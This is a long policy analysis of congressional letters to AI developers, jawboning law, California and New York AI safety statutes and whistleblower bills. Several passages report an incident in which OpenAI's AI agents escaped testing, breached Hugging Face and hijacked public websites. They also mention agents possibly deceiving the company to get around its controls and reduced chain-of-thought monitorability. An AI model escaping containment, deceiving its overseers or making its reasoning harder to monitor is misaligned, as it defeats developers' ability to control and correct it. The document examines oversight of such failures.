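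Hawley's choice of subcommittee affects his legal position. He does not seem to have had the full committee chair's power to issue subpoenas alone, so he probably needed that chair's help, the senior Democrat's consent or a vote. OpenAI might also have argued that tests inside a private company have little to do with disasters. In response, Hawley could have pointed to his question about what would happen if AI agents hacked into banks, utilities or critical infrastructure.

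Hawley's main charge was that OpenAI had been "reckless" to continue testing after it detected the problem. Stanciuc considers the charge well founded because OpenAI's own account supports it. That account shows that staff saw the warning signs in May and that the company resumed testing in July. But recklessness usually means going ahead despite knowing of a risk, and OpenAI says it had not understood what it saw. Hawley was right to request the internal communications, because they would show what people at OpenAI thought at the time.

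He also accused OpenAI of omitting important details from its report and of giving the outside investigators too little information. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, quotes his complaint that the investigators had "limited visibility" into what led to the attack and what followed. This complaint was potentially more serious than the charge of recklessness because much of what the public knew about the breach came from OpenAI and METR. If OpenAI had decided how much METR could see, the two reports were not fully independent.

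Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, made a similar allegation in a letter to Altman on 9 September, published in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). Citing new reporting and research, he wrote that the agents had hijacked public websites to coordinate their work and that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. He added that OpenAI's changes had made its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, harder to audit and more prone to deception.

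Part of that last allegation has some support from inside the company. By his own description of his job, Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, had worked to find out why "chain-of-thought monitorability" had dropped in Astra-class models. A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. If that reasoning becomes less informative, the model is harder to audit. His account does not show that the model was more deceptive, or that OpenAI had knowingly put profit before safety, as Blumenthal suggested.

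A third senator, Maryland Democrat Chris Van Hollen, asked Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to information about the safety of OpenAI's models. OpenAI publicly answered him and Hawley with a single statement, although only Hawley had the authority of a subcommittee chair and had opened an investigation. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans called the breach "an important moment for AI safety" and pointed to the report the company had already published, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026).

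Whether it sent Hawley the records by 1 October does not appear to be public. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that by that day Hawley was arguing that AI developers should face product-liability standards. Under such standards, a company in Hugging Face's position might be able to sue for its losses without relying on a safety pledge. Blumenthal favoured mandatory audits under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Hawley had introduced in 2025. The bill would require developers of advanced systems to give the Department of Energy information before release. It predates the breach, so the investigation may have strengthened the case for the bill but did not prompt it.

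### The fired safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, and the company says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

Twenty House Democrats, including Casar, wrote to Altman on 29 October about the firings. They asked 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

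The legislators called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", a suitably cautious term because the facts were in dispute. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, while they say they never gave its confidential information to anyone outside the company. Both statements could be true if those rules cover more than confidential information. The legislators asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Full answers would resolve much of the dispute, although a company has legitimate reasons to be careful about discussing former employees in public.

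The firings also bear on the Hugging Face inquiries. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety committees, states that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the breach and that Balesni also worked on the incident. Hawley and Blumenthal had complained that OpenAI restricted the outside investigators, and a month later the company dismissed Korbak. The timing may be a coincidence, but Korbak and colleagues make a good point that if conduct that is normal one month is a reason for dismissal the next, other employees will not know what they can safely tell outsiders.

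When OpenAI told senators in 2024 that its policies protected employees who raised concerns, it was referring to an internal hotline and to reports to the authorities. Neither covers communication with Redwood Research, so OpenAI had not clearly broken a promise. The House Democrats therefore asked for a new promise that OpenAI would not fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

They also cited new reporting in the New York Times that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If this is right, it weakens OpenAI's defence that nobody understood the danger and greatly strengthens Hawley's charge of recklessness.

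OpenAI's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the warnings, and Casar learned of the omission from a newspaper. Leaving the warnings out was probably not a crime, since Casar was not writing for a committee, but it made the reply seriously misleading about how much the company had known. It also shows how little a legislator can learn from a company's written answers alone.

On the day of the October letter, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the breach with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The result warrants some caution because OpenAI built the monitors after it knew what to look for, but it suggests that the two employees were right to ask for better monitoring.

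In their last request, the legislators said OpenAI had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked Altman to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. His agreement would be another voluntary commitment by OpenAI. No public reply from the company has come to light. In late November, leading Democrats called for new restrictions on AI after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

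### Whether committee probes drew fuller answers

| Inquiry | Main complaint | Could the sender issue a subpoena? | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padilla and Welch to three chatbot companies, April 2025 | Harm to children | No | Character.AI said it was in contact with the senators |
| Hawley to Meta, August 2025 | Harm to children; possibly misleading the public | With the senior Democrat's consent or a vote | A short press statement; Zuckerberg declined to testify |
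| Hawley to five chatbot companies, September 2025 | Harm to children | With the senior Democrat's consent or a vote | None known |
| Casar and colleagues to OpenAI and Anthropic, August 2026 | Security failures | No | Written replies from both, without the logs |
| Hawley to OpenAI, September 2026 | A security failure; withholding details | Probably only with consent or a vote | A short press statement |
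| Casar and colleagues to OpenAI, October 2026 | Dismissal of researchers; security failures | No | None known |

None of these inquiries was mainly about the White House or Seoul commitments. The Hugging Face breach shows why those pledges were of little use to legislators. In the White House commitments, companies promised to test whether their models could help someone break into computer systems, and OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests when its agents got out. The companies had not promised to contain a model during testing. Legislators could cite the harm to Hugging Face without having to argue about the spirit of the pledges, as Google DeepMind's critics did.

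Judging by what is public, committee probes did not get fuller answers. The most substantial replies went to Casar, who had no subpoena power, while Hawley's three investigations produced two press statements and a refusal to testify.

This is weak evidence, because the two kinds of inquiry make different amounts of information public. Casar posted online the replies he received, but a committee may keep documents private for months while its staff read them, and Hawley had invited the chatbot companies to negotiate confidentiality. Meta or OpenAI may have sent him thousands of pages. An outsider also could not have judged from press statements how well companies cooperated with the House investigation of drug prices.

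The cases also differ in too many other ways to compare cleanly. All three committee probes came from one senator, Hawley, so they may reflect his approach more than how committees work. He asked for internal records, which take work to gather and are risky to hand over, while many of Casar's questions could be answered in a letter. OpenAI had also just finished investigating the breach when it replied to Casar, so it had most of the material ready.

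The fairest comparison is between how OpenAI treated Casar and Hawley over the same breach, although Casar wrote a month earlier and asked for different things. If Hawley's subcommittee publishes OpenAI's internal messages from May and July 2026, it will have obtained something Casar's letters did not. If it publishes nothing, outsiders will not be able to tell whether OpenAI refused to cooperate or Hawley lost interest.

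## Whether letters are a proper and sufficient way to hold developers to account

Defenders of legislators' letters have to answer two opposite criticisms. Some critics say letters are too weak because a developer can choose which questions to answer, so Congress should use subpoenas or pass laws instead. Others say letters can be too strong because an official should not press a private company to do something the law does not require.

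### The case for letters

A letter is fast and costs almost nothing. In 2024, OpenAI replied to the five senators nine days after they wrote. New York's legislature passed its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but developers do not have to comply until January 2027. A written reply also commits a company to a version of events that others can check, as critics did with Jason Kwon's account of the compute pledge.

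Some legislators see these letters as a step towards legislation. Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan wrote to OpenAI partly to find out whether Congress needed to intervene, and Richard Blumenthal was already sponsoring an AI safety bill when he wrote about the Hugging Face breach. Even an evasive answer is useful to them, because it shows what a law would have to require.

Other defenders argue more generally that elected officials ought to put public pressure on companies. Alex Abdo, quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo*, argues that a government could not govern effectively if it could not speak out forcefully on current issues. Lakier's *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning* (2026) quotes Daphne Keller, who points out that voters elect politicians to advance stated policies and thinks it would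 be perverse if winning office meant politicians could no longer voice those policies. Neither was writing about AI safety, but both arguments apply to it.

### The jawboning objection

Jawboning is informal pressure by officials on a private party to do something the officials have not legally required. Lakier gives the example of President Kennedy, whose critics accused him of jawboning in the early 1960s when he threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. Today the word usually refers to pressure on technology companies over what people can say on their services.

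Will Duffield of the Cato Institute calls jawboning "an extraconstitutional method of speech regulation" (quoted in Calvert 2026, *The JAWBONE Act*, American Enterprise Institute). The R Street Institute, another think tank that favours free markets, lists "a pointed letter" among the ways to censor indirectly. In *Jawboning Little Tech*, the investment firm a16z worries about a member of Congress phoning an acquaintance at a technology company, and argues that start-ups are often the least able to refuse.

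The objection also has supporters on the left. In July 2025 the Democratic senator Ed Markey wrote to AI companies about Republican complaints that their chatbots were biased. He called the use of congressional investigations to change what the platforms say "dangerous and unconstitutional" (Office of Senator Markey, 2025). Since he wrote to the companies himself, he presumably objected to the Republicans' purpose and not to letters as such.

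The objection is serious, because an official who uses a phone call to get what a law would have required avoids public debate and a possible court challenge. It applies less to the letters to AI developers, because legislators published most of them. Anyone can read what Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI and decide whether they were bullying the company.

### How US courts separate persuasion from coercion

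Courts have held since *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that officials may try to persuade a company to stop distributing someone's speech but may not coerce it. In that case, a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of publications it considered unsuitable for children, reminded them that it could recommend prosecution, and had the police follow up. The Supreme Court ruled that this was an unconstitutional "system of informal censorship".

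The closest court case to a legislator's letter to an AI developer is the Ninth Circuit's *Kennedy, Jr. v. Warren* (2023), which involved the same Senator Warren. In September 2021 she wrote to Amazon's chief executive to complain that the company's search results promoted books with false claims about COVID-19, and singled out *The Truth About COVID-19*. She asked for a public report within 14 days, a plan to change the algorithms and answers to four questions. The book's authors and publisher, together with Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked a court to make her remove the letter from her website, retract it and send no more like it.

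They lost. The appeals court considered four factors, which it did not treat as a complete list:

- **Word choice and tone.** Warren accused Amazon of "peddling misinformation" and described its conduct as "potentially unlawful". The court thought this was strong language but still a request, and noted that she did not follow it up when Amazon went on selling the book.
- **Authority.** A single senator has no power to punish Amazon. The court thought that the same letter might be inherently coercive if a prosecutor had sent it.
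- **How the recipient understood it.** Nothing showed that Amazon had changed its algorithms in response, or that it felt it had to.
- **Consequences.** Warren did not threaten any. The court called this perhaps the most important factor, though a threat can also be implied.

Judge Bennett agreed with the result but thought a reasonable reader might find parts of the letter coercive. Warren belonged to the Senate majority and sat on a subcommittee that dealt with online commerce. She could have referred Amazon to the Justice Department, pushed for hearings and subpoenas, or introduced a bill to retaliate. In his view, a legislator can have some coercive power even if she can't impose a penalty.

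A year later the Supreme Court decided a case about a much more powerful official, Maria Vullo, who had run New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. The National Rifle Association (NRA) alleged that she had threatened the insurance market Lloyd's with enforcement action unless it cut ties with gun-promotion groups. All nine justices agreed that this would violate the First Amendment, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*. The Court said Vullo was "free to criticize the NRA" but could not threaten the companies she regulated in order to suppress its advocacy, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides NRA v. Vullo*.

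The justices did not find that Vullo had done any of this. They had to assume that the allegations were true because the lower court had dismissed the suit before trial, as The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024) explains. The Supreme Court's rule still stands, although the lower court dismissed the suit again in 2025, according to the references in an encyclopedia entry, *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

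The Court treated an official's power as relevant but not decisive, since a recipient will feel less free to ignore a request from an official with greater and more direct power. Justice Gorsuch added that the four factors are only guideposts, and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, notes this approvingly. He would ask whether the official's conduct as a whole could reasonably convey a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech.

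Lakier argues that this undermines the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, because a court can no longer assume a lone legislator is harmless. A committee chair can threaten to hold a hearing, and a member of the majority may credibly threaten to support a costly regulation. Lakier is probably right about the reasoning, but Warren would probably still have won, since she made no threat and let the matter drop. Even a company that faced a threat might have no remedy, because the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause gives legislators immunity for legitimate legislative work.

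### Letters that ask for safety information

Under this test, a letter that only asks a developer about its safety work is almost certainly lawful, whoever sends it. The rule protects speech from suppression. The five senators who asked OpenAI about its computing power and employment contracts were not trying to suppress speech, and one of their aims was to let former employees speak more freely.

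A second reason comes from the principle behind *Vullo*, that an official may not do indirectly what the Constitution forbids her to do directly. Congress may demand information directly if it has a legislative purpose, and two states already require safety reports by law. This argument does not cover every question, because a company could still challenge a particular disclosure requirement as compelled speech.

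Josh Hawley's letters to Meta and OpenAI come closer to censorship because he wrote as a subcommittee chair and might have obtained subpoenas. But a subpoena for documents is a lawful way to get information, so the possibility of one does not make his requests censorship. It would be different if he had offered to drop the investigation in return for changes to what the chatbots said about politics.

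A legislator's specific request matters more when a letter concerns a model's answers than when it concerns testing. The senators who pressed Meta to have its chatbots refer users to mental health services were asking for different output, but that is hardly censorship of a viewpoint. A similar letter about how a chatbot describes a president would be viewpoint censorship. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* (2025) reports that two First Amendment experts thought *Vullo* gave AI companies a strong defence against such pressure. Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, had written to AI developers under consumer protection law. The free-speech group FIRE warned that every developer would learn from his letter that one politically sensitive answer could bring an investigation. Bailey could open one himself, which a senator writing alone cannot do.

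Some critics define jawboning more broadly than the courts do. According to Lakier, Duffield's examples include a letter in which Senator John Thune asked Facebook leading questions about its exclusion of conservative views. A senator who asks why a company has not published its test results plainly wants it to publish them. But if every pointed question counted as improper pressure, legislators could hardly investigate a company before writing a law about it.

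In October 2026, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused. This request is the most open to the charge of jawboning, in the older sense of the steel dispute, because no law required a pause and they were asking for a costly change in how the company did business. But they were in the minority and had nothing to threaten OpenAI with, so this was persuasion.

Congress is considering a stricter rule against jawboning. The *JAWBONE Act*, which Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced in June 2026, would let people sue federal agencies, officers and employees who coerce a broadcaster, an online service or an AI provider into adding, changing or removing lawful expression. It would probably not affect legislators' letters, because its definition of an agency covers the executive branch and members of Congress are not normally counted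 as officers or employees of the United States. Even if it did, it would not cover a request for test results, because such a request does not ask a developer to change what its model produces.

The bill also lists factors for judging whether a message is coercive, including whether it led the recipient to act against its own policies. This factor favours letters about broken promises, since a legislator who asks a company to honour its pledge is asking it to follow its own policy.

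### What California and New York require

Legislators in California and New York decided that voluntary disclosure was not enough. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law that California's governor signed that September. In it, the legislature finds that leading developers already publish safety frameworks but that not all report consistently and sufficiently, and concludes that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" is necessary. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains nearly the same finding. New York's governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

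| | Letter from individual legislators | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | At any time | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who must disclose | Nobody | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to those with annual revenue over $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
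| When a new model comes out | Whatever the company chooses to provide | A public report by the time of deployment; large developers must summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | The same |
| After a critical safety incident | Whatever the company chooses to provide | A report to the state within 15 days of discovery | A report to the state within 72 hours of establishing, or having good reason to believe, that one occurred |
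| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No duty | A report to a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Whatever the company chooses to provide | Large developers send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months | The same |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
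| Who can seek the penalty | Nobody | The state attorney general | The state attorney general |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement identifying their main owners and contacts, and can fine them $1,000 a day for not filing. Both laws let developers redact trade secrets and sensitive security information from their public documents, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Kwon had no such duty when he did not answer the senators' questions.

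The penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with just over $500 million in revenue would pay at most about 0.2% of that revenue for a first violation, and the biggest developers earn many times as much. An analysis from the California Assembly records that legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. The prospect of a public lawsuit by the attorney general may matter more to a developer than the fine.

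### Whether the laws would have settled the earlier disputes

Either law would have made the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro much easier to settle, assuming Google used enough computing power to train the model. A developer's report is due by the time it makes a model available to others, so a card that came 22 days later would have been late. Google could have cited an exception for releases whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, but that would be hard to argue about an app open to hundreds of millions of people. The laws would not have given PauseAI's signatories everything they wanted, because a developer has to describe the extent of outside evaluation but does not have to name the evaluators.

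Large developers must follow their own safety frameworks, so an attorney general could sue over the kind of departure that Zvi Mowshowitz alleged in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. But the company writes the framework, so it can make vague promises, or change them if it publishes its reasons within 30 days. The Seoul commitments had the same weakness.

Neither law requires a developer to disclose how much computing power it gives to safety research, so a senator who wants to check on the compute pledge still has to ask.

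California's law would have dealt with part of the whistleblower complaint. It bars developers from preventing staff who work on critical safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the attorney general or a federal authority, and from retaliating against them for doing so. It does not protect every employee, or a researcher who takes concerns to an outside group, so it may be little help to the three people OpenAI fired in October 2026. New York's act has no comparable section.

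The Hugging Face breach is the best-known failure of control at an AI developer, but it might not have triggered a duty to report under these laws, which makes it the most awkward case for people who want to rely on them. A critical safety incident generally requires a death, an injury or catastrophic harm, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The breach apparently caused none of these. It might still qualify if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but OpenAI could dispute that.

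Even if the breach qualified, the reporting duty would have added little to what the public knew. OpenAI disclosed the breach the day after its staff identified it, well within both deadlines. The required report is a "short and plain statement" and is exempt from public records laws. Representative Greg Casar wrote a letter, received a longer answer, and published it.

SB 53 may also make such letters more effective. It bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban also applies outside official filings. A large developer that lied to a group of senators writing on their own behalf would probably commit no federal crime, but California could now sue it. The ban would not cover a misleading answer about a smaller risk.

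### Where the disagreements lie

Defenders of letters and supporters of binding duties disagree mainly about facts, namely how much companies withhold when they are free to do so and whether letters lead to laws or replace them. Supporters of binding duties can point to the reported staff warnings that OpenAI left out of its reply to Casar. Defenders of letters can reply that a reporting law covers only what its drafters thought of, while a legislator can write about a new problem the day it becomes public. A legislator can accept both arguments.

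Even OpenAI has said it wants mandatory national safety requirements, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). That makes it harder to portray binding rules as an attack on the industry. But a company can support rules in general and still oppose specific requirements, and it may prefer one national standard to several stricter state ones.

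The disagreement about jawboning is mostly about principle. Someone who thinks officials should ask companies only for what the law requires will object even to a polite letter that has no effect. Defenders of letters will answer that the companies volunteered their safety pledges, often standing beside the officials who announced them, and can hardly complain when legislators ask whether those pledges were kept. This is a good answer for letters about pledges, but a weaker one for requests that go beyond any pledge, such as the request to continue the pause.

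It is also unclear whether developers feel threatened. R Street Institute complains that the courts have made coercion nearly impossible to prove, and a company that gave in would have reason to hide it. But the larger AI developers do not seem intimidated, since Meta and OpenAI declined some requests or left them without a public answer. The small makers of companion chatbots may have felt more pressure, as a16z's argument about start-ups suggests.

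Critics of jawboning and supporters of binding duties both prefer a rule that legislators debate in public and a company can challenge in court, although they may disagree about whether a particular rule is good. A subpoena for safety records should therefore trouble critics of jawboning less than a menacing letter, since it rests on legal authority. The exception, raised in Markey's complaint, is that a subpoena can also be coercive if the committee's real aim is to change what a chatbot says about politics.

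## Whether the letters changed anything

Much of the case for legislators' letters depends on what they can lead to: a reply, new information, a change in the company's conduct, or further action by legislators. A reply is the easiest to get, and a company may give one to almost anybody. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done to keep them. Six answered, although she had no power over any of the companies. Her article appeared in July 2024, the same month the five senators wrote to OpenAI.

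The other results are harder to trace to a letter, because journalists, whistleblowers and protesters were complaining about the same conduct at the same time. A company may also have decided to change its behaviour before the letter arrived.

### OpenAI's changes in 2024

Most of what OpenAI changed in 2024 was already under way by 22 July, the date of the first letter.

| Date in 2024 | Pressure on OpenAI | What OpenAI did |
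|---|---|---|
| 17 to 23 May | Vox publishes the terms of the exit agreements | Promises not to cancel vested equity; releases most former staff from the ban on criticism |
| June | Current and former employees publish Right to Warn | Decides to let current and former staff sell shares on equal terms, according to CNBC |
| 13 July | The public learns of the whistleblowers' complaint to the SEC | Says it has already removed the non-disparagement terms |
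| 19 July | Grassley's staff request records | |
| 22 July | Five senators write | |
| 29 July to 1 August | Grassley's staff contact OpenAI again; Grassley writes | Kwon replies to the five senators; Altman mentions talks about government testing |
| 8 August | Warren and Trahan write | |
| 29 August | | Signs a testing agreement with the US AI Safety Institute |

The letters deserve little credit for the end of the exit agreements. The senators' letter, published by Senator Brian Schatz's office, cites Vox's reports from May, which had already forced OpenAI to retreat. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the company "backed down in the face of media coverage" while the law offered little protection. They were arguing for a new law, so they had a reason to stress how little the existing one had done, but the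 dates support their account.

The senators got Kwon's written confirmation that OpenAI would not enforce the old terms, which would make it more embarrassing for the company to break its word. Grassley wanted copies of the new agreements, which would have been better. A year later, Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* could report only that OpenAI "claims to have since rectified" the old terms. If Grassley ever received the copies, the public did not learn what was in them.

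The testing agreement looks more like a success. OpenAI signed it five and a half weeks after the five senators asked for government testing. According to Wang and colleagues, it lets the institute access OpenAI's models directly to assess their risks.

But Altman disclosed on 1 August, ten days after the senators wrote, that his team was already working on an agreement. The talks could have begun in those ten days, though it seems more likely that they began earlier. Anthropic, which had received none of the three letters, also signed an agreement with the institute on 29 August. OpenAI could have signed for the same reasons Anthropic did.

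The letter may still have had a small effect. Five senators were waiting for an answer, which gave OpenAI a good reason to announce the talks early, and after that the company would have looked bad if the talks had failed. Only people who took part in the talks could say whether this made a difference.

OpenAI also published its internal policy on raising concerns. This change best matches what the letters asked for, because the five senators had asked about the company's procedures for complaints and retaliation, and Warren and Trahan had asked for every recent version of the employee handbook. But the employees behind Right to Warn had called in June for safer ways to raise concerns, and OpenAI was also facing a complaint to the SEC, so any of these pressures could have been enough to prompt the change.

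It is doubtful that the policy had much effect. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right in her case or in that of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed that October. These cases suggest that a published policy has not given employees much confidence that OpenAI won't retaliate against critics, though they do not prove that it does.

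### New information from OpenAI

The letters produced few new facts. Kwon disclosed the anonymous hotline, and the Press Herald reported his statement that OpenAI had consulted more than 100 outside experts about the risks of GPT-4o. The number of experts is weak evidence of the quality of the tests, since the dispute was about how much time the testers had.

The Decoder noted that OpenAI had posted several statements on X, "possibly in response to the letter", including one about the Safety and Security Committee it had set up in May. If the letter prompted that post, it led OpenAI to publicise something it had already done. The senators learned almost nothing on the questions where an answer could have damaged the company, such as how much computing power its safety researchers had received.

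Kwon's reply was more useful as material for further questions. Orrick (2024), a law firm, lists OpenAI's letter to the senators as one of the five subjects that Warren and Trahan told Altman to address. Warren and Trahan could not have asked how many people had used the hotline if Kwon had not revealed that it existed. Correspondence has this advantage over a single round of questions, although nothing public came of it here.

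A legislator's letter can also spread a mistake. In its summary for clients, Orrick repeated Warren and Trahan's misattribution of Kokotajlo's "lost confidence" remark. Readers tend to trust a footnoted letter from two members of Congress, so an error in one can spread further than it would in a newspaper column.

### Grassley's whistleblower bill

The most substantial development after the 2024 letters was the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025, nine and a half months after he wrote to Altman. The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists five co-sponsors, including Brian Schatz, who had led the letter from the five senators, and Josh Hawley, who later investigated both Meta and OpenAI.

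The bill would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if it involves no illegal conduct. That answers the main complaint in Right to Warn about ordinary whistleblower laws. Sayidali and colleagues point out that federal law has used the same standard for decades to protect government employees. The standard is also easier to meet than the one in California's SB 53, which covers only catastrophic risks.

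Sayidali and colleagues apply the bill to the Hugging Face breach. Suppose an OpenAI employee had seen the risk beforehand, believed it was a serious danger to the public, and told a government body. Current law leaves it unclear whether OpenAI could have fired that person, because no single federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct. Under the bill, the employee would have had a good claim if fired for the report.

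An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with back pay and damages. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a plain-language guide to the bill, puts the back pay at double the amount owed and says employees could take their warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own employer. A researcher who confides in an outside safety group does not obviously fit that description. The bill might therefore do little for people like the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, whose dispute with the company was partly about contacts with outsiders.

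Some evidence suggests that Grassley's letter led to the bill. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* mentions the letter to Altman as background, and the letter and the bill address the same problem. But a press office tends to present a senator's work as a continuous effort. LawAI, a legal research organisation, credits the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork with helping to convince lawmakers that they needed a new law. Grassley had also worked on whistleblower protection since the 1980s, and he had the whistleblowers' letter before he wrote to OpenAI.

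He would probably have introduced something like this bill even if he had never written to Altman. The letter and the bill both look like responses to the same scandal. The letter may still have helped him if his staff learned something from OpenAI about how its agreements worked, or if the company's failure to answer publicly made voluntary cooperation look less promising, but there is no public evidence of either.

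The bill has not become law. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter still showed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself. His office publicised a letter in which 22 groups urged the health committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support the bill.

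In June 2026 Grassley and the Delaware Democrat Chris Coons also filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues consider this version stronger, because it also covers contractors, and call it the proposal's best chance of a vote. Filing an amendment does not guarantee a vote, however. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the version of the bill that the full House had passed with the one from the Senate's armed services committee.

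Lori Trahan has also moved from letters to legislation. In June 2026, she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who also sponsors the House version of Grassley's bill, produced a broad draft AI law. It would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Depending on its final wording, the draft could suspend some of the state rules that now require what Trahan previously had to request by letter. The draft came almost two years after she and Warren wrote to Altman, too long a gap to support a strong claim that their letter led to it.

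### Google after the British letter

The clearest effect of any of these letters was a disclosure by Google. PauseAI gave its letter to TIME before publishing it, and Google then admitted to the magazine that the British institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the model's release.

Judging by the timing, the letter probably prompted Google's answer. Google had not answered when Fortune (2025) asked about government testing four months earlier, and it had no other obvious reason to disclose the fact in the last week of August. A cross-party accusation from 60 legislators also made it harder to stay silent. Alternatively, the company may have become more relaxed about a model that was by then five months old. The legislators needed a journalist to get the answer, however, since Google seems to have given them no public reply.

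Whether Google changed its conduct is harder to establish. Its next big test was Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025 with a model card on the same day. Google said in the launch announcement that it had given the British institute early access, and it named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among its outside assessors. It had done none of this at the March launch.

Google thus met most of the signatories' request for details about each model's testers, though "early access" is not an exact date. Publishing the card on the same day does not show that Google also accepted their definition of deployment or their call for a timetable. Gemini 3 Pro came out as a "preview", and Google had also published a card with the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in April. Google may have kept its rule that experimental models need no card and not released an experimental version this time.

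Google had also started to publish model cards promptly before the letter appeared. It released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, with a model card on 1 August 2025. By then, Google had faced months of criticism in the press and a protest outside its office, so PauseAI could claim some credit for the improvement, although its letter came too late to have contributed.

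Google also faced legal pressure. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and California's SB 53 was due to take effect in January. A company preparing for SB 53 would have had good reason to publish its card on time in November. But SB 53 does not require developers to name their testers, so the letter better explains why the card named them than why it was published on time.

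The letter could not have prompted the known ministerial statement in Parliament on Google's compliance, which came more than seven weeks earlier. Parallel Parliament dates the question to 2 July, two days after PauseAI's protest, and the answer to 7 July.

In its background paper, PauseAI gave two reasons for holding Google accountable: to preserve the legitimacy of the international AI summits and to make it easier to pass AI regulation. The letter was poorly suited to the second goal. Its signatories came from four legislatures and more than ten parties, which made it look impressive but left no one in particular responsible for following up. Schatz and Grassley could introduce a bill to address their complaints. A backbench MP or a member of the Lords can introduce one too, but it has little chance of becoming law without the government's support.

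### What research can say about letters and pledges

Most research on congressional oversight concerns government agencies. In a 2018 law review article, for example, Brian Feinstein found that failings at an agency were less likely to recur if Congress had held an oversight hearing about them. There is less reason to expect the same effect from a letter to OpenAI. Agency officials have strong reasons to satisfy the legislators who question them, because Congress sets an agency's budget and can rewrite its powers, and the Senate confirms most agency heads. A developer has much less to lose, and a letter is less serious than a hearing.

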